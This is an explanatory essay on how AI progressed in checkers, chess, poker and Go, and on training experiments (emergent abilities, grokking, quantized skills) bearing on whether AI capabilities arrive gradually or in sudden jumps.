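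Before the rematch, Schaeffer's team improved nearly every part of Chinook. The new computer had twice as many processors, each five times as fast, and could search at least two plies deeper. Tests suggested that searching deeper still would help little, so the team also worked on Chinook's knowledge. Its opening book became twelve times as large, and its endgame tables grew from about 40 billion positions to 148 billion. The programmers also found several glaring errors in the evaluation function, some of which could have made Chinook lose games. In Boston in August 1994, the first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health, and doctors found that he had cancer. Chinook became champion, but nobody knows whether it was yet the better player.

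Chinook's improvement is easier to see in its other results. It lost 7 of 99 match and tournament games in 1992, but only 1 of 196 in 1994 and 1995, and a programming error caused that loss. Afterwards its rating was 2712 and the best human's was 2632, which gives Chinook an expected score of about 61% against that player.

AI Impacts counts about 38 years in checkers from beginner level in 1956 to superhuman play in 1994. The start could be as late as 1961, which would shorten the span to 33 years, and the end is also uncertain because the match was unfinished. Researchers neglected checkers after Samuel's win, so the span is weak evidence of how long the problem would have taken with continuous work.

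### What it means to solve a game

Solving a game is different from playing it better than anyone else. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play, without a way to achieve it. For example, mathematicians know that the first player can always win the board game Hex, but on large boards nobody knows how. A weak solution also supplies a strategy from the starting position, and a strong solution gives the correct result for every position that can arise.

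Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, showing that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, as grandmasters had suspected for decades. They calculated the result of every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on, using the earlier results each time. By 2005 they had covered all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces. They also searched forward from the opening moves until they reached positions whose results they had already calculated.

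Checkers has about 500 billion billion possible positions, far too many to examine. But a proof that a player can avoid losing needs only one adequate reply to each of the opponent's moves. Players must also capture whenever they can, which reduces the choices. The search from the opening examined roughly 100 trillion positions, or about one in five million.

The answer became known suddenly, but the work behind the proof advanced gradually, and the number of pieces in the tables measured its progress. Going from eight pieces to nine multiplied the number of positions by about ten, and going from nine to ten by about nine. The team finished the tables for up to eight pieces in 1996, after seven years of work, and then stopped because the whole problem was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, better computers let them repeat those seven years of work in a month. The number of pieces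 in checkers is limited, unlike the number of exponents in Fermat's theorem, so an outsider who knew these figures could have predicted the proof at least roughly.

The proof barely changed Chinook's strength. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the program was already much better than every human player by 1996. The proof turned a program that almost never lost into one that could not lose. It did not make Chinook as good as possible at beating people, since a strategy that guarantees a draw may miss chances to win. Chinook's programmers had earlier dealt with this by having it choose drawn positions where its opponent could easily make a mistake.

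### The belief that chess needs general intelligence

Chess became a central problem in AI partly because many people saw skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon both hoped that work on chess would help with much more important problems, and Turing connected this work with his ambition to build a brain. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov said he sometimes saw deep intelligence and creativity in the machine's moves.

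The belief was reasonable when only people could play chess well, since people use the same brain for chess and for everything else. Early researchers therefore tried to copy how experts think. They found it very hard to write down what experts know, and programs that relied mainly on search did better. According to Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two. A machine that searches that much faster can do without most of what the champion understands about the game.

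Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, made the old belief precise by defining a problem as AI-complete if the methods that solve it could also solve any other problem that requires intelligence. Tic-tac-toe fails this test, since a perfect tic-tac-toe program gives no clue how to do original mathematics. Chow thought chess failed too, and guessed that the same was true of every two-player strategy game that people can actually play.

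Chow was replying to the logician Harvey Friedman, who had suggested that someone might still beat the computers at chess by discovering a decisive new idea. Chow doubted it because of what had happened in Othello. Othello players had learned a few powerful ideas, such as keeping many moves available while limiting the opponent's. But as computers improved, players found that close endgames often depended on a sequence of exact moves with no explanation except that they worked. Chess endgame tables showed the same thing. No general idea could replace that much calculation, and programs have only moved further ahead of people since then.

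The history of chess gives some reason to doubt claims that AI can't do a task until it gains a particular ability. Faster computers and many modest software improvements were enough for computers to play chess well, even though human-like understanding had seemed necessary. Similarly, a job that people now say requires continual learning, for example, may turn out to be possible without it.

Still, smooth progress in chess is weaker evidence about general intelligence than it first appears, because Shannon described the central idea before anyone had a complete working program. Almost the entire record therefore shows what happened after that insight. The record does fit Christiano's view that the first version of a powerful idea is usually weak, since Bernstein's program used the right basic design and played like a beginner. But that program also ran on the extremely slow computers of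 1957, while Byrnes expects enormous data centers to be available when his undiscovered algorithm is found.

The ratings also did not measure how close machines were to other abilities. In 1997 a forecaster could have used them to estimate when a home computer would match Kasparov, but not when a computer would hold a conversation. They did not help even with Go, the most similar problem. Ten years after Deep Blue's victory, Chow still described the best Go programs as "hopelessly bad", and the methods that had worked so well in chess seemed unlikely to improve them.

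## Poker, Go and programs that learn several games

The search methods behind chess programs do not work for poker, because poker players cannot see each other's cards. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. When a player faces the first bet, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards, and the player has to choose a single way of acting against all of them. Poker is a good test of whether one key idea can speed up progress in a field, because researchers published a key idea in 2007 and there are measurements from before and after it.

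### Hidden cards and regret

A poker player who bets only with strong cards will soon find that everyone folds, so good play has to be partly random, with bluffs at the right frequency. Rock-paper-scissors also requires random play at the right frequencies. If someone plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper will win 40% of rounds and lose 30%. At a dollar a round, the first player loses an average of 10 cents per round.

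This loss is the strategy's exploitability, the average amount it would lose to a perfect opponent who knew it. Playing each option a third of the time reduces exploitability to zero. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and professionals commonly aim to win 50 from weaker opponents.

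The method of 2007 is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A program plays against itself many times. At each decision it keeps a running total of its regret for each action, meaning how much better that action would have done than the mixture the program played. It then chooses by this rule:

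chance of an action = its positive regret / sum of all positive regrets

If no action has positive regret, the program is equally likely to choose any of them. Suppose a player has put six chips into the pot and can fold, call or raise. The values below are invented.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in round 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Value in chips | −6 | +1 | +2 |
| Regret, given an average result of −1 | −5 | +2 | +3 |
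| Chance in round 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Value in chips | −6 | +1 | −4 |
| Regret, given an average result of −2 | −4 | +3 | −2 |
| Total regret | −9 | +5 | +1 |
| Chance in round 3 | 0% | 83% | 17% |

After round 1, raising looks best. But the opponent is learning too and learns to respond well to raises, so the player switches mostly to calling. The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead to that decision, assuming the player was trying to reach it.

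Zinkevich and colleagues proved that low regret at each decision means low regret over the whole game, and that the average of the strategies played approaches an equilibrium. Their bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

CFR's practical advantage was that its memory use grew more slowly with the size of the game. A game with ten times as many decision points needed ten times the memory, compared with about a hundred times under the best earlier method. Zinkevich and colleagues also saved time by dealing random cards in each round instead of working through every possible deal, so one round involved only 18,496 of the 1.65 trillion states in their simplified version of poker.

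### Limit hold'em from Orac to Cepheus

The poker expert Mike Caro wrote Orac, the first serious poker program. It reportedly beat professionals in private tests in 1983, but it mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. Nobody officially documented its results, so its strength is unknown. In 1997 the University of Alberta's Loki, which counted how many possible hands would beat its own, played better than an average person.

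PsOpti, developed at the same university in the early 2000s, played real poker using a near-equilibrium strategy calculated for a much smaller version of the game. A strong player, Gautam Rao, beat it by exploiting its failure to adapt to him. Its developers concluded that modeling individual opponents "will almost certainly be necessary" for a program to surpass all human players.

This claim about a missing piece turned out to be wrong for limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes. A program has now nearly solved the two-player game, and it plays the same strategy against everyone. A program could win more money from weak players by modeling them, but it doesn't need to model strong players to avoid losing to them.

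Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer also doubted that anyone could solve a game this large, writing in 1997 that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". Ten years later Alberta's Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals, and in 2008 it narrowly beat a team of six. In January 2015 an Alberta group announced that its program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that 4,800 processor cores took 68.5 days to reduce Cepheus's exploitability to 0.986.

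"Essentially solved" has a precise meaning here. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day gets through about 61 million hands in 70 years. Luck changes the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (one standard deviation). To be 95% confident that a strategy is beatable, even a perfect opponent would need an average gain per hand of about

1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds

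That is one thousandth of a big blind, slightly more than Cepheus gives away. Bowling and colleagues also had Cepheus play the Alberta group's earlier programs. All figures in the table are thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Year | Exploitability | Loss when playing Cepheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | at least 175 | 75 |
| Polaris | 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22 |
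| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 1 | 0 |

One way to judge whether CFR caused a jump is to compare the sizes of the simplified games that researchers could solve. The early equilibrium programs used versions with about 10 million states. By 2007 several newer methods could handle 10 billion, and CFR then handled 1.65 trillion. If the earlier thousandfold increase took about four years, CFR's further 165-fold increase was equivalent to about three years of progress at the same rate. That is roughly as large a step as AlexNet's in image recognition, and well short of ten years of progress.

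Progress looks even smoother when measured by decision points. The largest poker game anyone had solved had about 4 million of them in 2005, 57 million in 2007 with CFR, and 38 billion in 2012. That number grew nearly fourfold a year in both periods. Three games are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that CFR sustained the earlier pace of progress without causing a jump, and that the older method could not have kept up because its memory needs grew so fast.

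The final step to Cepheus was larger. Between 2007 and 2012, the Alberta group's best exploitability fell by about a third a year. At that rate, getting from 37 to 1 would have taken nine years, but it took two, so Cepheus arrived about seven years early. Part of the gain came from an improved method called CFR+, which never lets an action's total regret fall below zero. In the table of invented values, the original method wouldn't try folding again until its total regret had risen by nine chips, but CFR+ would try it as soon as it proved useful. The rest of the gain came from better data compression and 900 years of processor time, and nobody has measured how much each of the three contributed.

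The programs' losses against Cepheus show no such step. They fell from 26 to 9 in the five years to 2012, and at that rate the remaining 9 would take less than three years to eliminate. The two measures differ because people and other programs rarely found the weaknesses that a perfect opponent would exploit. Polaris beat professionals in 2008 even though a perfect opponent could have won 235 from it, nearly a third of what a player who always folds would lose. In 2009 Hyperborean played better than before but became much more exploitable.

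### No-limit poker and the endgame

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player game has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 3 × 10^14 in limit hold'em, so the Cepheus approach of computing everything in advance is hopeless. These are the main matches against professionals:

| Program | Year | Hands | Opponents | Average result per hand (thousandths of a big blind) |
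|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 2015 | 80,000 | Four specialists, one at a time | −91 |
| DeepStack | 2016 | 44,852 | 33 professionals, one at a time | +492 |
| Libratus | 2017 | 120,000 | Four specialists, one at a time | +147 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | 10,000 | Five professionals at the same table | +48 |

Carnegie Mellon's poker program Claudico, which once bet $19,000 to win a $700 pot, lost its match. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes the result as a statistical tie because luck could explain the loss. Claudico's successor, Libratus, won its match, and luck is not a plausible explanation for that win. DeepStack won by a much larger margin than Libratus, but its opponents were a more mixed group, so the margin doesn't mean that it was stronger.

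Libratus prepared a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then calculated a finer one for the rest of each hand as it played. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes this two-stage design, in which the first stage is a "blueprint". Chess programs have always analyzed the current position during play, but this is much harder in poker because how often to bluff now depends on which hands the player would have bet earlier. An opponent can exploit a new calculation that ignores this. The new strategy therefore had to leave the opponent no better off, whatever cards they held, than the blueprint would have.

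Less than two years after Claudico's match, Libratus did 238 thousandths of a big blind per hand better against a team that included two of the same professionals. Without a comparable series of earlier matches, this gain can't be converted into years of progress. It also doesn't measure the value of endgame solving alone, because Libratus had several times as much computing time as Claudico.

DeepStack is evidence against a single decisive discovery. A different team built it during the same period, and it too recalculated its strategy during play, but it used neural networks to estimate the value of future situations instead of a detailed blueprint. When two groups succeed with different methods within a few months, the field was probably close to success anyway. The 2017 results look most like a period of fast progress in a field that had been building on CFR for ten years.

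Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. It still used a form of CFR. Its blueprint took about 12,400 hours of processor time, roughly 1/600 of what Cepheus needed, because the goal was a good strategy rather than a nearly perfect one.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go has no hidden information, but chess methods failed there too. A typical position offers about 250 moves, compared with roughly 35 in chess, and nobody could write a formula that reliably estimated who was winning. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong players, and each rank is worth about one stone of handicap. Professionals have a separate scale. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts the best program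 of late 1997 at about 6 kyu. That program needed an 11-stone handicap to win two out of three games against trainee professionals.

The next big idea was Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom used in his program Crazy Stone in 2006. Instead of applying a formula to a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from it and counts the wins. It spends most of its effort on moves that have done well but keeps checking the others. A common rule is to try next the move with the highest value of

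wins / tries + √(ln(total tries) / tries)

Suppose that move A has won 42 of 70 simulated games and move B has won 15 of 30. A has the better record, 0.60 to 0.50. But the second term adds 0.39 for B and only 0.26 for A, because B has been simulated in fewer games. B's total is therefore higher, 0.89 to 0.86, and the program tries B next.

By 2011 a program called Zen had reached about 5 dan on an internet Go server, ten ranks above the 1997 program. Go programs gained most of those ranks after 2006, so Monte Carlo tree search seems to have sped up progress for several years. It didn't bring programs to professional strength, and their improvement slowed again between 2011 and 2015.

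DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to this kind of search. A policy network picked out promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the 250, and a value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on many games between people and then had it play against itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of the five faster games. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017.

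Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes 2017 as the year when Go programs became superhuman. The three games that a program played against Ke Jie that May are too few to prove it was the better player, but a new version in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. On an Elo-type scale, the October version's odds of beating Ke Jie equal its odds against the May version multiplied by the May version's odds against him. If the May version would have won even one game in nine against Ke Jie, the October version was at least his equal.

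### How much of AlphaGo was hardware

Many people remember AlphaGo as the clearest jump in the history of AI. Coulom had expected a win over a top professional to take about ten more years. Before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that much of the apparent leap came from greater resources. Small teams had built the earlier Go programs, while 15 to 20 people built AlphaGo. Its largest configuration used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any Go program before it.

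DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it was rated about 2200, only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. More hardware alone raised the same program's rating to well over 3000, from amateur to professional level, or roughly 100 points for each doubling of the graphics processors. Brundage did not know how much extra hardware would have improved the older programs, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the new networks improved play.

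It does support Byrnes's view that a method discovered once computers are plentiful can cause a jump. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, the same methods running on newer hardware might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one jump.

The timing of AlphaGo's success was less surprising than its reputation suggests. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, a forecast Brundage counts as one year off. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who led the work on Cepheus, expected it within five years. Other teams were also adding neural networks to their Go programs. One or two people at Facebook raised their program by two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan.

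The margin by which AlphaGo and its successors surpassed human level is harder to reconcile with gradual progress. By one informal estimate, the best DeepMind system of 2017 was 7 to 10 stones stronger than the old trend predicted, and extra compute explained about 3 of them. The rest was equivalent to five or six years of progress. If that is right, AlphaGo was a large step but not a ten-year jump, and Go programs reached human level roughly on schedule even though their playing strength was by then well above the trend.

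Hardware also explains less of the later progress. After the match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo became "its own teacher" (DeepMind, 2017). The October 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, which Brundage had said would be more impressive. It played on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips and won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Training it took a great deal of computing, but playing no longer required a large cluster.

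Both sides of the wider debate can cite AlphaGo. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* says its algorithms contained no genuinely new insight, only known methods combined with excellent engineering. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky, who agrees that AlphaGo contained little new technology and thinks this makes the broken trend more worrying. If combining known methods can cause a leap, forecasters cannot rule one out because no great discovery is in sight.

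*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* also raises the question of whether progress in Go would have jumped if there had been money to be made from it. Brundage's reports on team sizes and hardware fit Christiano's explanation that a rich company had entered a neglected field. Progress in AI could jump in the same way if a large company suddenly adopted an unfashionable approach.

### One system for several games

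In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Within hours of starting to learn chess, it was stronger than the version of Stockfish DeepMind used for comparison. One learning method worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

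AI Impacts lists AlphaZero among the arguments for expecting jumps. AlphaZero may have been far ahead of trend in the ability to play many games with the same system, even if it was not far ahead in any one game. AI Impacts had not investigated whether this was true, and said it depends on whether anybody had been trying to improve that ability. It added that a single case among many areas of AI would not make jumps much more likely elsewhere. But if AlphaZero was a substantial jump on a measure people had worked on, AI Impacts would expect more jumps around the arrival of AGI.

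Since 2005, researchers had held yearly contests on a similar problem, general game playing, in which programs received the rules of unfamiliar games and had only minutes to prepare. AlphaZero had hours and thousands of specialized chips for each game, so it would not have qualified, and its results provide no data on progress by the contests' measure. It was probably far ahead on the looser measure of how well one method can play several famous games, but few people had been competing on that, so it is weak evidence for a jump in a crowded field.

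AlphaZero could not play poker, because its search worked only for games in which both players see everything. Student of Games, which DeepMind researchers published in 2023, removed that limit by combining self-play and guided search with a form of CFR. It played chess, Go, no-limit poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which one player's position is mostly hidden. It beat the strongest openly available poker program but was much weaker than AlphaZero at Go. It gained breadth but lost peak strength, as the gradual view would predict for an early version of a more general system.

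Language models learned chess without being built for it, because their training text included the moves of a huge number of games. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played at about the level of a decent club player, around 1750 Elo, although it sometimes tried illegal moves. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general-purpose models on Google's Kaggle platform, but several entrants lost pieces through beginners' mistakes, and a small chess program on a phone would have beaten any of the entrants.

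A forecaster tracking only the best chess rating would have seen nothing of interest in these models, although they could also write code and summarize contracts, and handled a far wider range of tasks than Stockfish. Models that can run software are even harder to compare with chess engines, because they can play seemingly perfect chess by starting Stockfish. A chess test then measures their access to a tool more than their own ability.

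### Has AI begun to cross the human range faster?

AI Impacts (2020) compared how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks. The table adds figures for backgammon from Grace and for poker from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, and uses the more exact figures for chess and checkers.

| Task | Stretch covered | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman, 1957–2006 | 49 |
| Checkers | Beginner to superhuman, 1956–1994 | 38 |
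| Go | Beginner to superhuman, before 1987 to 2017 | More than 30 |
| Backgammon | Much of the human range | About 20 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Limit hold'em | Above average to essentially solved, 1997–2015 | 18 |
| Labeling photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

The shorter times are mostly for newer tasks, but this doesn't prove that crossings have become faster. StarCraft came out in 1998, so no program could have spent 40 years on it by 2020. A comparison of finished crossings leaves out new tasks that will turn out to be slow. Skill ranges also differ in width. An untrained person can recognize most of the objects in a photograph, and training helps mainly with details like dog breeds, so the ImageNet range is much narrower than the range from a chess beginner to the world champion. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* divides the same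 ImageNet record differently. It defines beginner level as about twice the human error rate and gets four years from beginner to superhuman.

Comparing different parts of the human range within one game avoids some of these problems. Go programs took at least 24 years to get from beginner level to Zen's 5 dan rank, then six years to pass the best professionals. In chess, by contrast, progress slowed slightly as programs approached and passed the champion. Brundage found that programs for Atari video games were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before their average score reached about six times the human one. The Go and Atari cases suggest that learning programs can pass through the upper part of the human range within a few years, at least when a large company works on the problem.

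General intelligence might behave differently from any of these games. Grace notes that chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, and makes a very rough estimate of the effect of doubling brain size. Brain size varies among people by about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so the doubling would raise intelligence by roughly two standard deviations. If half of that carries over to chess, where a standard deviation is about 300 points, the doubling would add about 300 points. An AI that scaled like this would cross the human range far more quickly than chess programs did. But the estimate treats a correlation among ordinary people as causal and extends it far beyond the sizes of real human brains, so it doesn't settle the question.

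A reader commenting on Grace's post raises a better objection to using the width of the human range in games. Grandmasters differ from beginners mainly because they have practiced for years. The chess range therefore reflects both general ability and training, and the range of general ability alone could be much narrower. Chess may even have become a popular contest because practice helps so much. If an AI's general ability improves, and it can then learn any particular skill quickly, the 49 years that chess took may be a poor guide to how long it would need to go from an average worker's ability to a leading scientist's.

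The methods that succeeded in one game usually needed major changes for the next. Alpha-beta search worked poorly in Go, and AlphaZero's search could not handle poker. CFR has found somewhat wider use. Bowling and colleagues mention related algorithms for making robust decisions where there is no opponent, which might be useful in medicine. Games also have fixed rules and indisputable results, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each outcome. An AI learning to run clinical trials might get a single result only after years, and even then people may disagree about what went wrong. AI may not improve at this kind of work as steadily as it did at games through self-play.

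## Experiments on sudden gains during training

The records of game-playing programs reflect the combined effects of new ideas, faster hardware and larger budgets, which experiments can separate. Researchers who train a model themselves choose its size, data and scoring method, and they can repeat the training and test the model at many points during it. If an ability appears abruptly, they can check whether the scoring method exaggerated the change or something inside the network changed suddenly.

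### Abilities that appeared as models grew

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted them. The GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 calculations scored no better than chance, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

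In one of these cases, GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the cause was its design, which lets it read only from left to right. Google's PaLM later passed the test without the change they had proposed, at 540 billion parameters but not at 62 billion. The larger model took almost nine times as much compute to train. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues used, compute budgets would increase that much in about a year and a half. A gain that looks sudden when plotted against model size can therefore be gradual over time.

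### Ten steps in a row

In 2023 three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. (This is Rylan Schaeffer, not the Jonathan Schaeffer who built Chinook.) Many tasks give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

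chance of a correct answer = p^n

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The last improvement adds less than one correct step but raises the success rate by 55 percentage points. A model that gets only half of its steps right would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it would look no better than a model that can't do the task at all.

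Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they marked whole answers right or wrong but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In a large public collection of tests that uses 39 scoring methods, they found that two all-or-nothing methods accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

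Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six of their tasks, the models' prediction error was already falling while their scores were flat, but this did not reveal the model size at which the scores would rise. Still, someone who needs a program cares whether all of it works, not how many steps are correct, so usefulness can jump while accuracy per step rises slowly. The objection shows that such a jump is predictable if somebody measures accuracy per step. It doesn't cover every case, and Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought it had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

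### Abilities that start at a fixed loss

Scores on some tasks stay flat and then rise, even under graded scoring. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's pretraining loss with its results on 12 tests. On eight tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and math word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. A model would have that loss if it always gave the right token a probability of 1/9.

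For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also recorded the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, which is a graded measure, and still found the threshold. But scores began to climb only gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. In the terms used for technologies, this is an acceleration rather than a jump.

A flat average score can also hide changes in performance. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on easy questions first rose and then fell, while results on hard questions fell and then rose. These trends canceled out, and the average rose sharply only when results on easy questions began to improve again. Results within each group had been changing well before that rise.

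The loss figure of 2.2 cannot be applied to other developers' models. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities only if their training data have the same composition. A company that adds more mathematics to its data changes which abilities correspond to a given loss.

### Grokking

The most dramatic sudden gains come from tiny networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). In one experiment, a network trained on half of all possible division problems modulo 97 memorized them in under 1,000 steps. It showed almost no ability on the other half until step 100,000, but got nearly all of them right by about step 1,000,000. They called this late leap grokking.

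How long a network takes to solve unseen problems depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a related task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the problems, removing one percentage point lengthened the delay by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappeared, and the network improved on seen and unseen problems together.

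Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took such a network apart. Theirs had one layer and learned addition with 113 numbers from 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. They found that it turned each number into an angle on a circle and added the angles, using the rule

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network did this for five speeds of rotation. Knowing that, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of training and delete either those five components or everything else, to see how much the network relied on the five at each stage.

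| Passes through the training data | What was happening inside | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | The network memorized the answers | Low |
| 1,400–9,400 | The general method formed alongside the memorized answers | Still low |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorized answers faded away | Rose to nearly 100% |

The model had learned the general method before its accuracy on new problems began to rise. Anyone who tested the hidden part separately would have seen the progress, as with Bostrom's general reasoner.

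Nanda and colleagues could build their test only because they had already studied the finished network, and they could not predict when the sudden gain would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that researchers typically obtain such measures this way. Grokking may also be less common in large language models because, as Du and colleagues point out, these models usually have more training text than they can fit, although they might still overlearn some patterns in it.

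### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

If single abilities can appear abruptly, it is odd that the overall loss of language models falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first. If the need for the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after n skills

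remaining avoidable loss ∝ n^(−α)

One experiment used α = 0.4. At that value, predicting text requires the tenth skill about 4% as often as the first, and the hundredth only 0.16% as often. The model learns each skill all at once, but learning one of the later skills lowers the loss too little to see. Each doubling of the number of skills learned removes about 24% of the remaining avoidable loss.

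In the experiment, small networks learned 500 artificial subtasks of this kind. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved fairly abruptly, and the average loss fell along the predicted curve. The results for real language were less clear. Michaud and colleagues tested models of up to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. The models suddenly became able to predict some words at a particular size, but for most words, predictions improved at several sizes. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) offers a rival theory in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. The overall loss curve looks much the same under both theories, so it can't show which is right. Separate curves for different groups of examples are more informative. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues that divided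 the loss this way and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

For the debate about AGI, the important question is how large one of these skills could be. Michaud and colleagues measure a skill's size by how often text requires it. Predicting the next word rarely requires noticing a subtle error in a long proof, so a model could acquire that skill with almost no change in its loss, even though the skill might be very valuable.

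The model also treats skills as independent, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) identifies as a gap. If a hundred skills depended on one other skill, they might arrive close together, as the missing-piece argument requires. Small networks show hints of such dependence. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) found that networks learning algebra passed through the same sequence of abrupt stages on every run, though the later skills arrived more gradually.

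### The same training with a different seed

Most charts of emergence show one model of each size, but a training run also depends on a random seed, which sets the network's starting values and often the order of its data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues' *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mastered the longer sums and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The same split appeared with a graded measure of error.

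As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually, but the most common result flipped from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably see that flip and assume that size alone determined success. Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold, at three layers. No network with fewer layers succeeded, and some with three did, but most runs did not succeed until the models were much larger.

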